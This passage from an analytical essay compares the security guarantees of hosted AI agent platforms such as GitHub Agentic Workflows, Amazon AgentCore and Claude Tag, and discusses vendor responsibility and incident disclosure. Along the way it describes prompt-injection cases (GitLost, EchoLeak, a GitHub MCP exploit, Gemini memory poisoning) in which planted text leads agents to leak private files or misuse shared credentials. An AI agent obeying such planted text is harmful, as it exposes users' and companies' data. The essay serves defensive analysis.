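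In March 2026, four months before Noma published GitLost, GitHub announced plans for rules based on the role of an item's author and on whether a repository is public or private. The author rule now exists as a filter for public repositories, which automatically removes material by anyone except owners, members and collaborators when the agent fetches it with a tool. But the text of the issue that starts a workflow goes through a separate cleaning step, which neutralises markup, links and mentions and would leave an ordinary sentence intact. GitHub's architecture page does not describe a rule based on repository visibility, the one that would stop a private file from appearing in a public comment.

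Claude Tag reads messages in a private Slack channel only when someone calls it from inside that channel. Pluto Security found that even a member of the channel could not get its contents from elsewhere. This rule does not cover connected services. If an administrator connects a sales database to a channel, everyone in the channel can query it through Claude, including people with no account on the database.

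### What the providers promise

The next table compares four products against the guarantees. "Promised" means the provider describes the protection as standard, and "optional" means the customer has to set it up. "Unstated" means the documentation named here contains no such promise, though a contract or another page might.

| Guarantee | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Amazon AgentCore | Claude Tag in channels | Claude Managed Agents |
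|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Promised: a separate container for the agent | Promised: one microVM per session. The Instances option lets agents share a machine | Promised: one sandbox per thread | Promised: code runs in a sandbox, apart from the harness |
| Credentials | Promised: the agent holds no secrets | Optional: a service stores outside keys. Code can read the role's credentials | Promised: keys stay outside the sandbox. Everyone in the channel can use them through Claude | Promised: vault keys stay outside the sandbox. The customer matches vaults to users |
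| Memory | Unstated | Optional: AWS advises dividing it | Promised for private channels. Public channels share memory | Promised: none by default. Stores are optional |
| Retrieval | Optional: depends on the token the customer supplies | Optional: depends on the role the customer sets | Promised for private channels. Administrators cannot turn off search of public ones | Optional: depends on the accounts connected |
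| Audience | Unstated. GitHub planned a visibility rule in March 2026 | Optional: filters on requests and responses | Promised for private channels, but not for connected services | Unstated |
| Provenance | Promised for material fetched in public repositories | Unstated: preventing injection is the customer's job | Optional: Claude cannot read thread replies from users whose role excludes them | Unstated |
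| Logging | Promised: network, model and tool activity | Optional: the customer turns on and reviews logs | Promised: a network log, without Git or MCP traffic | Promised: an append-only log of each session |
| Notice | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

The logging row doesn't show that the network log leaves out Git and MCP traffic. Pluto Security had Claude Tag create a GitHub issue and found no record of it in that log. GitHub would still record the issue, but under Claude's account. To find out which employee had asked for it, an investigator would have to combine GitHub's records with Anthropic's audit page and the Slack thread.

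OpenAI's workspace agents and Microsoft's Foundry also leave customers to choose whose permissions an agent uses. Microsoft 365 Copilot guarantees that it searches only what its user may read, but EchoLeak worked without breaking that guarantee. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that OpenAI's sandboxing, unlike Anthropic's, does not separate the agent's control loop from its tools. Anthropic itself draws this distinction, so OpenAI might choose a different comparison.

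### What standards bodies ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its first list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links many of the ten risks to incidents. EchoLeak appears under "Agent Goal Hijack", and an attack on Gemini's memory under "Memory & Context Poisoning". Another entry covers identity and privilege abuse, in which agents reuse, escalate or leak credentials they have inherited.

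The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach but not how much it may decide alone.

The list is useful for identifying risks, but it is an awkward checklist for hosted platforms. None of its ten headings concerns separation between customers or notice after an incident. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also place the GitHub MCP exploit under supply chain vulnerabilities, although the planted text came from a GitHub issue and the server had no bug. A reviewer who checked only the sources of a company's software could miss planted text in the company's ticket queue.

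Government bodies have addressed agents more directly in 2026. NIST's notice is a request for information, so it sets no requirements. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies mainly concerns organisations that adopt agents. Its calendar bot example shows why an agent should have access only to what its task needs.

### Who should prevent an unsafe setup?

AWS explicitly takes responsibility for its infrastructure and for isolating microVMs. It makes customers responsible for permissions, for matching sessions to users, and for "Input validation and prompt injection prevention". Assigning customers the prevention of prompt injection is strange, since neither model developers nor security companies can reliably prevent it. It would make more sense to ask customers to limit the damage from injection, which they can do with narrow permissions and restricted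 outputs.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, criticises the many vendors that leave protection to the companies integrating their tools, or to end users, instead of enforcing basic safeguards. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* similarly attributes that product's security almost entirely to the customer's configuration. Pluto Security sells security products, so it has a reason to stress how much customers have to do.

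The dispute over Claude Tag shows the strongest arguments on each side. On 30 June 2026 Tenable reported to Anthropic that everyone in a channel shares the agent's access. Slack's own GitHub integration, by contrast, acts as the person who types the command, with only that person's access. Anthropic replied within two and a half hours that shared access was how the product's access model worked. Two days later it confirmed that it had passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) accordingly presents shared access as a design that administrators need to understand.

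Anthropic has good reasons for giving Claude its own account in channels. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that connecting one person's accounts suits a private assistant, but a channel agent works for many people at once. With its own account, Claude behaves the same way whoever asks, and nobody can accidentally give it a powerful personal login. People who want to use their own permissions can message it directly. Six days before Tenable's report, Anthropic announced that it planned to add optional checks on each user's permissions.

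Tenable's concern remains valid because a Slack invitation can now give someone access to services outside Slack. Anthropic's setup guide warns that connecting a service to a public channel gives access to anyone who joins. By default, anyone in the workspace can use Claude there, even without a Claude account. An administrator who skips the warning could give the whole company access to a customer database by changing one setting.

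Some combinations of permissions look dangerous even without any knowledge of the customer's business, such as letting one agent read strangers' text, open private files and post in public. The provider can see all three settings and could refuse to combine them until an administrator confirms the exception. Providers argue that only the customer knows who should see what, and this is true of many permissions. For example, Anthropic can't tell whether a customer's finance team should share a spreadsheet with legal.

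Providers already refuse some setups. Claude Tag never works in a channel shared with another company, and by default it does not work in any channel that includes a guest. GitHub's strict mode rejects a workflow that gives the agent write access or lets it contact any website. Refusal by default is therefore practical, at least where the provider can define the danger precisely. The customer would still be responsible for exceptions it knowingly approved.

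### Bounties without advisories

Customers can't respond to a flaw they don't know about. Companies usually announce serious flaws in a security advisory, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Security teams search the catalogue to check whether they use an affected product. In "Comment and Control", Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan for his report, but none published an advisory.

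Some vendors do not treat such reports as vulnerabilities. Slack and ServiceNow told other researchers that their products were working as intended. GitHub, responding to GitLost, treated the danger as a matter of configuration.

It is somewhat reasonable not to assign a CVE to a model's general tendency to follow planted text. A CVE entry normally describes a specific fault and the versions it affects, and this tendency has no fixed version. Adding an entry for every planted sentence that worked would make the catalogue less useful.

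The argument is weaker when the vendor has changed something specific, such as a tool that exposed keys or a page that loaded outside images. The customer may need to replace stolen keys even after the vendor has fixed its servers. Some coding agents also run in workflows where each project chooses which version of the agent to use. A project pinned to an old version may stay vulnerable, and its maintainers have little reason to update if nobody has told them about the flaw.

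Hosted services can receive CVE numbers. Microsoft published EchoLeak as a critical vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, although customers didn't need to take any action, and INCIBE's database lists a CVE number for a Dialogflow fault in Google's own cloud. Even without a number, a dated public page would meet most customers' needs if it described what an outsider could reach, when the exposure began and ended, and which keys to replace. It should also explain how the provider looked for misuse and whether its logs would have shown any.

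### What separation costs

Customers often buy a shared agent because they want it to combine several people's work. AWS's AgentCore offers both isolated microVMs and Instances, where two agents can run on the same machine, share files and work on one task. AWS warns that agents on an Instance are not isolated and can read each other's credentials, so every agent on the machine has to be trustworthy. This may be reasonable for a company running two of its own agents on one project, but it would be unsafe for serving two competing customers.

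Claude Tag's exclusion from channels shared with other companies also limits its usefulness. A manufacturer and its supplier may run a whole project in such a channel, and it is one of the places where an assistant could save the most time. Anthropic offers no exception, probably because the effects of a mistake there would spread from one organisation to another.

Even keeping secrets from an agent requires some compromise. GitHub found that coding agents need compilers and other tools that are already installed on the machine. Copying everything into a sealed container would have duplicated a lot of setup and required more network access, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and hides selected folders.

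Small teams have a different problem, which is maintaining all these permissions. Tenable recommends reviewing every set of credentials, every channel that uses those credentials and everyone who can join those channels. A bank can assign staff to that, but a company of six people probably won't do it more than once. Small teams may also lack access to the controls. Claude Tag can restrict use by role only on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, while the smaller Team plan can only limit use to people with a Claude account in the organisation.

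Four of the eight guarantees do little to hinder people who want to work together. These are separate execution for each customer, keys outside the sandbox, complete logs and prompt notice. The provider pays for most of them and can supply them to customers on every plan, so there is little reason to make them optional.

Memory, audience and provenance rules interfere with shared work, so the platform's customers need a way to relax them. The safest arrangement for a small team is to start with the rules on and make each exception easy to grant and see. Alice's company could begin with an agent that reads only the ticket it is answering. If the company's own customers keep asking about deliveries, she could mark the shipping schedule as visible to them. The agent would still have no access to the discount file, and nobody would have to write a rule to block it.
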